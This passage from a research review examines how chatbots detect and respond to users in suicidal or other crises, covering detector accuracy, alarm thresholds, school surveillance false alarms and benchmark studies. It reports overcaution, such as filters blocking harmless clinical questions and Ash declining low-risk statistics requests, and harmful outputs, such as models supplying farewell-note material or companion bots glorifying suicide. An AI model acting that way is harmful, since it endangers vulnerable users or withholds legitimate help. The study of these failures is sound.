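Areias and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines a trained classifier, a prompted model and the chat model. A 4-billion-parameter classifier, trained much like MindGuard, reads each new message with the full conversation history. Its developers tuned it to miss as few dangerous messages as possible. If it flags a message, GPT-5-chat checks the flag against written clinical criteria. If GPT-5-chat confirms the danger, the software inserts instructions for a safe response into the chat model's prompt before the model replies.

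The second check can only remove flags, so it can reduce false positives but can't recover a case that the classifier missed. On a public set of general prompts, it cut the false-positive rate from 10% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell by about one percentage point. On Reddit posts about mental health, the kind of message the system is for, it cut the false-positive rate only from 7.5% to 5.9%.

The main test used 662 simulated conversations, 400 of them with the safety system switched on. In those 400, the system flagged 92% of the risky conversations (a sensitivity of 0.92) and did not flag 85% of the harmless ones (a specificity of 0.85). All the false alarms were for harm to others rather than self-harm. Specificity was higher for single messages, at 0.96, but if each harmless message had an independent 4% chance of being flagged, about a third of harmless conversations with ten user messages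 would still raise a false alarm.

Performance didn't fall as conversations got longer, but only 47 of the 400 conversations had 19 or more turns, and none reached 50. Kalinich and colleagues found declines after many more turns than that.

Psychologists also rated how the chat models responded to risk, without knowing whether the safety system was on. The table gives the estimated percentage of responses in each category.

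| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with the system | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| None | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

Without the system, GPT-5-chat and Qwen usually responded to the danger in some way, but often too weakly, for example by mentioning a helpline and moving on. With it, they performed almost equally well. The size of the improvement is uncertain for GPT-5-chat, with a plausible range of 7 to 50 percentage points, compared with 39 to 74 for Qwen.

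The increase in responses that were too strong is small enough to be due to chance. But the psychologists rated responses only in conversations where they had seen a risk. The table therefore leaves out any case where the system wrongly flagged a harmless conversation and the chatbot began talking about emergency services, so the true rate of over-response is probably higher.

The study also can't separate the detector's contribution from that of the instructions, because it didn't test a chat model that had the same instructions from the start and no detector. GPT-5-chat checked the flags, which may have been easier because it had also helped turn real posts into the simulated patients' stories. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which sponsored the study, and the tenth received a fee from the company for scientific advice. An independent test with real users would be much stronger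 evidence.

### Cost, delay, explainability and typical errors

| Design | Extra computing | Added delay | Explanation | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | None | None | Only the reply | Responds too weakly, misses signs spread over many turns |
| Second model with instructions | High | Longest, especially if it writes out its reasoning | Can give written reasons | Refuses, depends on wording, may flag far too much if small |
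| Small trained classifier | Moderate | Short | A label and a probability | Misses cases unlike its training examples |
| Activation probe | Almost none | Almost none | Scores for each token | Reacts to alarming words, loses short warnings in long texts |

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) breaks down the cost of using a second language model as a detector into the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes. Rereading the history at every turn adds to the tokens read, and written reasoning adds to the tokens written. Prices per token differ about tenfold between small and large models, so a cascade that sends only a few messages to an expensive model saves a lot of money.

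A detector's delay matters more when its flag is used to change the reply. Sword Health's checks have to finish before the chat model replies, because they change the reply. Ash's classifier can run alongside the chat model because it only adds a banner. A probe can produce its score as soon as the chat model has read the message, which leaves time to change the reply.

An explanation helps a reviewer decide whether to act on a flag. A prompted model can write one, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced its verdict. A probe can show which words raised the score, but people can't interpret the thousands of numbers behind it. *GateWatch* (2026) replaces those numbers with short logical rules over features that researchers can interpret. For example, a rule might flag a message that mentions both a farewell and a deadline. Across 24 tasks, the rules used about four features each and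 averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a probe that used all of the roughly 16,000 features. Ordinary activation probes can be more accurate than either.

Detectors that need little compute still need suitable data. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes another monitoring method that adds almost no overhead, but reports that the method needs thousands of labelled examples for each task. Sword Health generated its examples of self-harm and harm to others using risk categories it had developed with psychologists. Nobody has a comparable set for grandiose plans, so a probe for Felix would have to be trained on a language model's approximations of such conversations.

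A probe also needs access to the chat model's activations. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors in financial answers, points out that a company therefore can't probe a model it uses through another firm's service. A small company that builds a budgeting assistant on a rented model would have to check Owen's messages with a classifier or a second language model, unless the model's owner ran the probe for it.

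## Setting the alarm threshold when true cases are rare

Whichever detector a company uses, it has to decide how high a score must be before the system acts.

### How many flags are right

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, depends on the detector's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

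The numerator is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share whom it flags at all.

In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 (0.15%) are in danger. Areias and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 for the Sword Health system. At those rates, it would flag 1,380 of the 1,500, but also about 149,800 of the other 998,500 users. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be in danger.

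A general chatbot would probably do better than this, because the harmless conversations in that test were about mental health and so looked much more like dangerous ones than a recipe request does. On a public set of general prompts, the same system had a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.88. At those rates, it would flag 1,320 users correctly and about 20,000 wrongly, for a PPV of 6%.

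The best activation probe in McKenzie and colleagues' tests caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates also give a PPV of about 6%. A second check can raise the PPV a lot. The last row of the table shows the result of adding a hypothetical check that keeps 90% of the probe's true flags and 2% of its false ones.

| Detector | Users flagged correctly | Users flagged wrongly | PPV | Share of all cases found |
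|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword Health system, mental-health conversations | 1,380 | 149,775 | 0.9% | 92% |
| Probe alone | 645 | 9,985 | 6% | 43% |
| Probe and second check | 581 | 200 | 74% | 39% |

Most flags are now right, but the system misses 61% of the people in danger. The assumption that the second check keeps only 2% of false flags may also be optimistic. Sword Health's second check kept about 16% of the first detector's false flags on general prompts, and nearly 80% on Reddit posts about mental health. If the check in the table kept 16%, the PPV would fall to 27%.

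At this base rate, a detector that catches 90% of true cases could flag no more than one harmless user in 740 if more than half of its flags are to be right. If it wrongly flagged a random 1% of harmless users each week, about 41% of all harmless users would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly.

### Results from live services

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage system used by Cerebral, an American online mental health company. The system screened 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022, of which 0.55% indicated a possible crisis. A filter first selected messages containing any of 275 words and phrases, and about 6% of those were true crises. A simple statistical classifier then scored the selected messages,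 and 66% of the ones it flagged were true crises.

This is close to the jump from 6% to 74% in the example above, but Cerebral's system also caught 97.5% of the known crises. Its task was easier in some ways, because many patients were writing about appointments or medication, and the researchers counted ambiguous messages such as "I need help" as crises. The 97.5% figure may be too high, because the researchers learned of a missed crisis only if staff noticed and reported it.

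The same research shows how much specificity depends on the harmless examples in a test. In an earlier test set, many of the harmless messages came from patients who had a crisis within the following week. Specificity there was 0.12, compared with 0.97 for the classifier in live use. A company that quotes a specificity should therefore describe the harmless messages in its test.

*Beyond Simulations* audits 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, from September and December 2025. It is one of the largest published checks of such a chatbot in real use. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the six authors. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it raised a concern that Ash's own safety classifier had missed, psychologists read the conversation.

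The audit confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of these, Ash had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three, which involved self-harm without suicidal intent, were the only failures the audit found in 20,000 conversations, a rate of 0.015%. On a set of test prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, however, 6.2% of Ash's replies contained potentially harmful content, compared with 18 to 52% for six general-purpose models.

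The two rates aren't directly comparable because the test counted harmful content, while the audit counted missing crisis resources. Every test prompt also involved risk, but most real conversations don't, so they can't produce a failure. Among the 80 confirmed cases where Ash responded without help from its classifier, the failure rate was 3.8%.

To look for cases that the judging model had missed, psychologists also read 600 random conversations without seeing its verdicts. They found six true cases, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all of them. But a sample of 600 can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.5%, or 100 in 20,000 conversations. The users had agreed to share their data for research, so they may differ from other users.

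The judging model flagged 11 of the 600 conversations, including all six true cases. Its specificity was 99.2%, yet only 55% of its flags were right. If the model were equally accurate on a general chatbot where 0.15% of conversations are true cases, only about 15% of its flags would be right.

The auditors also had to change their threshold partway through. In September, one concern in four runs was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists, and 84% of the conversations they read were false alarms. The psychologists couldn't keep up, so in December the auditors required three concerns in four runs. The share of false alarms fell to 49%.

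### Weighing a needless action against a missed case

Reviewers' time is only one reason to choose a particular threshold. The general rule compares two kinds of harm. Let p be the probability that a user is in danger, C_FP the cost of acting needlessly, and C_FN the cost of failing to act in a true case. If the system acts, it does needless harm with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when:

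p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

To apply this rule at Cerebral, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. The group settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%, but the live system used a threshold of 0.01. The 4.8% figure applies only if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, and Cerebral's were not entirely accurate. When scores are inaccurate, developers can try different thresholds on labelled data and choose the one with the lowest total of missed crises and false alarms, weighted by how bad each is.

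A needless question does far less harm than a needless visit from the police, so each action needs its own threshold. The harm scores below are invented, and a missed case scores 1,000 in every row.

| Action | Cost if needless | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gently ask how the user is | 5 | 0.5% |
| Offer a crisis line | 20 | 2% |
| Ask a human reviewer to read the conversation | 100 | 9% |
| Call the police | 1,000 | 50% |

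In the earlier example with invented likelihood ratios, the probability that Ruth was in a crisis was 0.75% after she said she wasn't sleeping, 13% after the remark about her sister, and 55% after the question about the dog. The chatbot would ask how she is after the first message, and a reviewer would read the conversation after the second. The third would narrowly justify calling the police. But if the ratios were wrong, the true figure could be only 13%, which is far too low to justify the call. Asking how she is would still be right, so that decision depends less on precise probabilities than calling the police does.

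The harm from a missed case also depends on what else the system can do. If Ruth would answer a question and accept help, calling the police would prevent little additional harm. If that lowers the harm from not calling them from 1,000 to 250, the threshold for calling rises from 50% to 80%.

Using several thresholds requires a detector that can tell mild danger from severe danger, and many can't. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compares moderation services, which companies use to screen harmful content, with language models given instructions for judging suicide risk. On the mildest category, the moderation services had an F1 of about 0.4, compared with 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The services did best at recognizing suicide attempts, but they put too many other cases in that category, so a company that used one to decide when to call the police would call too often.

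### What lowering the threshold adds

A developer can also apply the cost rule without trusting the scores, by counting the true cases and false flags that each change in the threshold adds. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports results for a model that used health records to predict suicidal behaviour in 7,560 people with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed such behaviour. The last column, calculated from those results, shows how many extra false flags come with each extra true case, compared with the row above.

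| Specificity | True cases flagged | False flags | Extra false flags per extra true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 75 | – |
| 95% | 12 | 375 | 27 |
| 90% | 19 | 751 | 54 |
| 80% | 33 | 1,502 | 54 |
| 48% | 47 | 3,914 | 172 |

Lowering the threshold is worth it as long as the number in the last column is below C_FN / C_FP. If missing a case is 100 times as bad as a false flag, the best of these settings is 80% specificity. At Cerebral's ratio of 20 to 1, flagging nobody would be better than using any of them.

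Suicide is hard to predict from health records. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies, covering 35 million records, that used machine learning to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Average sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82%, specificity from 91 to 95% and PPV from 6 to 17%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. The researchers judged most of the studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias.

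The share of high-risk labels that are correct depends on how common the outcome is in the group being assessed. This is true even if the model is equally informative in every group, with a high-risk label ten times as likely for someone who goes on to harm themselves as for someone who doesn't. In the general population, where the yearly suicide rate is 0.01%, about 0.1% of the labels would be right for suicide. Among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves, where the rate of repeated self-harm is 16%, about 66% would be right for that outcome.

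Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment first, and no better than older risk scales. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, an earlier review, had similar results. Across 88 studies, average sensitivity was 44% and specificity 84%. In the 36 studies that followed groups of people over time, 2.8% of high-risk predictions were correct.

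The models in these reviews mostly predict what a patient will do over the following months or years, while a chatbot's detector assesses what a user is expressing now, so the reviews don't show that chatbots can't recognize a crisis. A chatbot may correctly detect suicidal thoughts in a user who never attempts suicide. But the reviews do give a strong reason not to treat a flag as a prediction of what the user will do, or as grounds for labeling them "high-risk" for months.

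Some apparent false alarms may be real cases that were mislabelled. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* tested a model on conversations between clients and counsellors at SafeUT, a crisis text service. The model flagged 7% of the conversations labelled lower-risk and missed 38% of those labelled higher-risk. When the researchers read its errors, they found real signs of higher risk in many of the supposed false positives. Such labelling errors can make a detector's measured PPV too low.

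### False alarms in schools

American schools have used software to look for danger in private writing for years. Bryan and Lurye report in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (2025) that roughly 1,500 school districts use Gaggle, which scans what students write on school accounts. Independent figures on its accuracy are rare, and the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization that has sued over school surveillance, notes that the industry usually hides data on how accurate its alerts are.

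*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to data the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

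Officials judged that a little over a third of the alerts pointed to a real issue. That is much better than the 6% in the calculations above, but a real issue need not have been a danger to life. The data also don't show how many students in danger the software missed. District officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Lawrence has since dropped Gaggle, but Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district now uses a competitor's software for the same kind of monitoring.

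The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what adults do next. In 2023, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. According to her mother, the police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under such a law, the threshold for calling the police is about as low as the threshold for a talk with a teacher. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

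A human check helps only if it can stop the response. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* describes an October 2025 case in which a camera system, which analyzes images rather than text, mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun at a Baltimore County high school. School officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the police came anyway. Four students allege in a lawsuit that at least six patrol cars arrived and that some officers had drawn their guns.

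### What false alarms cost

A false alarm that reaches a user can lead to missed cases later, because it can make them less willing to confide in the chatbot. Areias and colleagues warn that unnecessary interventions can disrupt support and cause people to disengage. Someone who mentions a past suicide attempt and immediately gets a list of emergency numbers may not mention a new attempt.

The Sword Health system in the first example would produce about 151,000 flags a week per million users. If each flag takes five minutes to review, that would require 315 full-time reviewers. The probe with a second check would produce 780 flags, which two people could review. At the same rates, a service with 800 million weekly users would need about 252,000 reviewers for the first system and 1,300 for the second. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start to dismiss true ones.

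Some interventions do lasting harm. Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for mental health assessment. The figures don't show how many of those students needed it, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that a very large number of children remember such assessments as traumatic and damaging.

Other false alarms may do little harm, or even some good. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* quotes a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who says that alerts let her meet students she might not otherwise have met. However, one student who had to see the principal over a mildly violent short story found it "a bit much", though she said she was glad the school was being safe.

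Her school specializes in the arts. About one in four of its students wrote something that triggered an alert, compared with about one in ten across the district. Fiction and poetry could explain the difference, but the school's students may also be more distressed. A novelist who uses a chatbot may also trigger false alerts with their fiction every working day.

Doctors and researchers also get worse service when a filter mistakes their questions for dangerous ones. *Beyond Simulations* reports that Ash directly answered only about 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated very low risk, such as requests for national statistics. Three versions of GPT-5 answered all of them. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters that block dangerous medical questions before they reach a chatbot. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of the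 harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Companies can therefore sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more cases by choosing a better detector.

### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless users overall, but 5% of those who write in a dialect that was rare in its training data. If this group makes up a tenth of harmless users, it gets half of the false alarms.

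O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, warn that algorithmic bias may make students from marginalized groups more likely to be flagged. They didn't measure this, because they studied the websites of 14 monitoring companies rather than the alerts. Ten of the companies reported using AI to flag students' activity, but only six reported having people review the flags. According to a Center for Democracy & Technology report cited by the Knight Institute, school monitoring has flagged or blocked content about race and revealed private details about students' sexuality.

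Even if a detector is equally accurate for everyone, some people can face more errors than others. Twelve of the 14 companies monitor students around the clock. O'Daffer and Bloss point out that students whose only device comes from the school are monitored more heavily. A student whose family can't afford another computer has more private writing scanned, and therefore more chances of a false alarm.

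Evidence on chatbots is even more limited. Swaminathan and colleagues checked patients aged 18 to 21 separately, because young people may use different slang, and found that Cerebral's system worked about as well for them as for everyone else. But those patients sent only about 40 crisis messages. Areias and colleagues gave 40% of their simulated patients a racial minority background, but a language model wrote the patients' messages, so we can't tell from the results how the system would handle the way real people from those groups write.

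Measuring differences in false-positive rates between groups of users takes many harmless conversations from each group. With 100 conversations per group, a rate of 1% would produce about one false alarm and a rate of 2% about two, a gap that could easily be chance. With 5,000 per group, the same rates would produce about 50 and 100. A company also has to know which group each user belongs to, which chatbots usually don't ask.

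## How the model's replies should change

A flag is useful only if the chat model then replies differently. The table lists the possible changes from least to most intrusive, from asking one extra question to refusing the request.

| Change | Example | Cost to the user if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a direct question | Asking Ruth whether she is thinking about suicide | An unexpected question |
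| Slow down | Finishing Owen's budget before discussing any bet | A short delay |
| Stop praising the plan | Telling Felix what could go wrong with his app | Less encouragement |
| Withhold a detail that was harmless earlier | Not calculating the bet that would clear Owen's loan | Having to work it out alone |
| Name sources of help | Giving Ruth the number of a crisis line | Feeling labelled or dismissed |
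| Switch to a more careful model | Sending Felix's next message to a model with better training on signs of mania | A sudden change of tone |
| Decline the task | Refusing to write Felix's appeal for his friends' savings | Losing help with a legitimate task |

A system doesn't have to make these changes in order, since a user who intends to die tonight needs a crisis line in the next reply. Asking a question is the mildest change and often the most useful, because the answer gives the system new evidence. If Ruth explains that the dog belongs to an aunt who has just moved into a care home, her question about it is no longer a warning sign.

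Withholding a detail achieves little if the user can easily find it elsewhere, and Owen could work out the size of the bet himself. The chatbot should also tell Owen that it is leaving something out. If it gave him a vague or wrong figure instead, he might rely on it.

Companies already switch models partway through conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models, a practice that has angered some users.

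### Replying to Ruth

When Ruth says her sister would have an easier life without her, the chatbot should stop editing the cover letter and ask whether she is thinking about suicide. "Are you okay?" is too easy to brush off. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, treats a clear, direct question as best practice. It gives the worst rating to a chatbot that doesn't clarify an ambiguous remark, or that steers the user towards saying no with a question like "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?"

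If Ruth says yes, the chatbot should ask whether she intends to act, and how soon. It should give her one crisis line instead of a page of links, and ask whether someone could be with her this evening.

If she says no, the chatbot can go back to the cover letter. It shouldn't repeat the question after every message, because Belli and colleagues also mark down repeated or rigid safety questions. But her question about the dog is a new sign, so the chatbot should ask again before it sends a list of animal shelters.

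### Replying to Owen and Felix

When a user is considering a risky bet or a grand plan, the model should state the downside in numbers, look for a first step the user can reverse, and suggest getting an outside opinion.

Suppose Owen owes £2,000 and wants to borrow £2,200 against his car to bet on a match that either team is equally likely to win. The bookmaker pays £10 in winnings for every £11 staked. If Owen wins, he gets back £4,200 and can clear both debts, but if he loses, he owes £4,200 and could lose the car. The bet costs him only £100 on average, which makes it sound almost reasonable, so the chatbot should describe the bad outcome as well as the average. With £150 a month to spare and ignoring interest, he could repay £2,000 in 14 months, but £4,200 would take him 28.

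As a first step, Owen could call a debt adviser or wait until after the match to decide about the loan, since neither would commit him to anything. The adviser could also give him an outside opinion, as could his partner if it's safe to tell them. A smaller bet isn't a good first step, because losing it would give him another loss to chase.

Felix's chatbot should first admit that its earlier praise was too strong and say what evidence is missing. If he has £9,000 in savings and spends £1,800 a month, he can manage for five months without a salary. If the app fails, each friend who puts in £10,000 could lose all of it. He could keep his job while he tries the app on one street for a month, and ask his friends for criticism before he asks them for money. The best person to consult is someone who has nothing to gain from the plan and hasn't heard the chatbot's case for it.

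The chatbot should treat Felix's two messages differently. He is entitled to resign, so it could draft that letter once he has seen the figures. The appeal puts his friends' savings at risk, so the chatbot should decline to write a one-sided version and offer to write one that states plainly that they could lose everything. If he has also stopped sleeping, it should encourage him to see a doctor before he sends either message.

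Flatly contradicting Felix could make him defensive, but a chatbot should sometimes contradict a user. OpenAI published a sample reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges that the user is frightened and says that no aircraft can do this. It then suggests ways to calm down and people to talk to, and ends by asking what feels most frightening.

The large tests of chatbot replies cover suicide, psychosis, domestic violence and similar dangers, but not gambling or investment, so the advice for Owen rests on arithmetic and on what gambling operators do. Nobody knows how often chatbots follow that advice.

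### OpenAI's figures from 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI published some of the earliest large-scale figures on improving a model's replies. It updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, then compared it with the August version on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and related symptoms, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies fell by 65 to 80% in real use.

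The new model complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of the test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the other 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The company also wrote the guidelines and ran the automated scoring. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies, but they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so a model that scores 91% can still give many replies that some clinicians would reject.

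Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (May 2026) describes a later test of six major newer models by an outside company, Mpathic of Seattle. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but they had trouble when the risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation.

### Recognizing a crisis without acting on it

In DistressBench, released in October 2026, Rein and colleagues measured how often models recognize a crisis but still leave out what the user needs. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others.

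Each conversation has its own criteria for a good final reply, about ten on average, with weights from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of them, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 criteria of their own. Three language models then voted on whether a reply met each criterion. The score is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

If a conversation has criteria weighted 20, 15 and 5, a reply that meets only the first and last scores 25/40, or 62.5%.

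The researchers tested 25 models. Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%, Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest at 41.2%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Reference replies by clinicians scored 98.7%, although the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria while they wrote. The best model met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

| What the criteria covered | Median model | Best model in that category |
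|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifying the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful replies than at giving useful ones. The low score for disclaimers matters less than it seems, because the drafting instructions put a criterion about them in every conversation. Scores rose only slightly with urgency, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

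Rein and colleagues then looked only at replies that met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. In 35.3% of these (12,824 of 36,337), the model missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service or safety step. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. Models fully recognized the crisis in only about two-thirds of replies, so about 44% of all replies both recognized it and included every specified action.

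In a random sample of 200 conversations with incomplete replies, 94.5% still included some route to a person who could help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In 8%, the model offered no route that was adequate for the risk. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, it had offered a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one the judges scored. The 35.3% figure therefore mostly reflects incomplete or generic guidance rather than a failure to offer any help.

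Rein and colleagues showed 22 models pairs of replies, one that failed a criterion and one that met it. For criteria that made up 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the compliant reply when shown the criterion, but didn't prefer that reply without it. In 39.4% of the explanations about missing resources, models argued that leaving the resource out had been right. The researchers don't settle whether the models or the clinicians had the better standard.

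These results suggest that specific instructions could help, as they seem to have in Sword Health's system. But when the researchers gave a model its own description of what was missing, its new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

Longer replies also tended to score higher. The winning model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh. A frightened person may not read a reply that long. The researchers found only weak evidence that the score matches clinicians' overall opinion of a reply, so a high score doesn't prove that the reply would help.

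Refusing to answer can also be the wrong response. One model returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that checked only whether the model refused would have counted all of these empty replies as passes.

### Offering support and finishing the task anyway

A chatbot can also give the right phone number and then complete the task that made the conversation worrying. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, examined this in 77 model versions (Jordan News, *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, 2026), using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* described the results in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

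The researchers measured 14 behaviours related to mental health. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes, creative writing about suicide and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, models told the user to seek support and supplied the material in the same reply. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied it without expressing concern, but the user still receives the material.

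Some of these failures probably begin when the model misses the user's distress. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting this kind of distress. In other cases the model has clearly detected something, since it offers support, but it still answers the request. Ruth's chatbot would make that mistake if it gave her a crisis number followed by a list of animal shelters. A test that checks only for a crisis number wouldn't catch it.

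### Asking questions or reciting a hotline

Two other tests examine whether chatbots find out how much danger a user is in. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an early version of VERA-MH against clinicians' judgment. The study used 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language model rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI.

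Half of the 90 conversations got the worst rating, "high potential for harm", because the chatbot never confirmed whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, though none got it for failing to detect risk. Fifty got it for poor guidance to human care, including 11 in which the chatbot gave no valid round-the-clock crisis line. Some of the simulated users weren't at risk, so these failures were probably more common among those who were.

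The language model's ratings matched the clinicians' consensus well, with an alpha of 0.81. The clinicians disagreed with each other about 25% of the time, most often with one choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". Bentley and colleagues mostly work for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed the clinicians.

The current version of VERA-MH has 100 simulated users, up from ten. Its developers told these users to leave if they thought the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many left in apparent frustration. Repeating a safe sentence can therefore drive a person away, although simulated users may be quicker to leave than real ones.

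*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of dangers. It covered 33 models in 125 configurations, which differed in the instructions and the amount of reasoning. Each configuration talked to the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. The patients' problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes several at once. Some patients were not at risk.

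The configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement but only 79.9 on exploring risk, where individual scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Exploring risk means finding out what the danger is, how soon it could happen, what is making it worse and what protects the person. Weaker models were often supportive without asking the questions that would show whether the person was safe.

Telling the model to respond therapeutically wasn't a reliable fix. It raised the score for handling risk in 24 of 61 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37. Some weak models improved a lot, one by almost 18 points. Having the model reason more raised the score in nine of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 21, though the average drop was less than one point. Sword Health's instructions may have worked better because the model gets them only after a confirmed flag.

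In K-Bench, GPT-4o both played the patients and judged the replies. Its judgments matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of all items but only 87% of those about exploring risk. The scores are therefore least certain for exploring risk, which is also where the models differ most. Even so, the best models do much more than give a hotline number.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, did far worse than most general-purpose chatbots in conversations with simulated users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots. A language model played six users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model marked harmful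 behaviours such as glorifying suicide, validating harmful beliefs or replacing professional care.

| Chatbot | Conversations in which it recognized the risk | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Replika and the Character.AI characters | 44–58% | 77–93% |

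Grok recognized the danger almost as often as Claude but was far more harmful. Across the general-purpose chatbots, recognition was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (correlation −0.165). The companion apps were often warm, but they referred users to crisis help 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. The "Therapist" character on Character.AI had the highest rate of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours.

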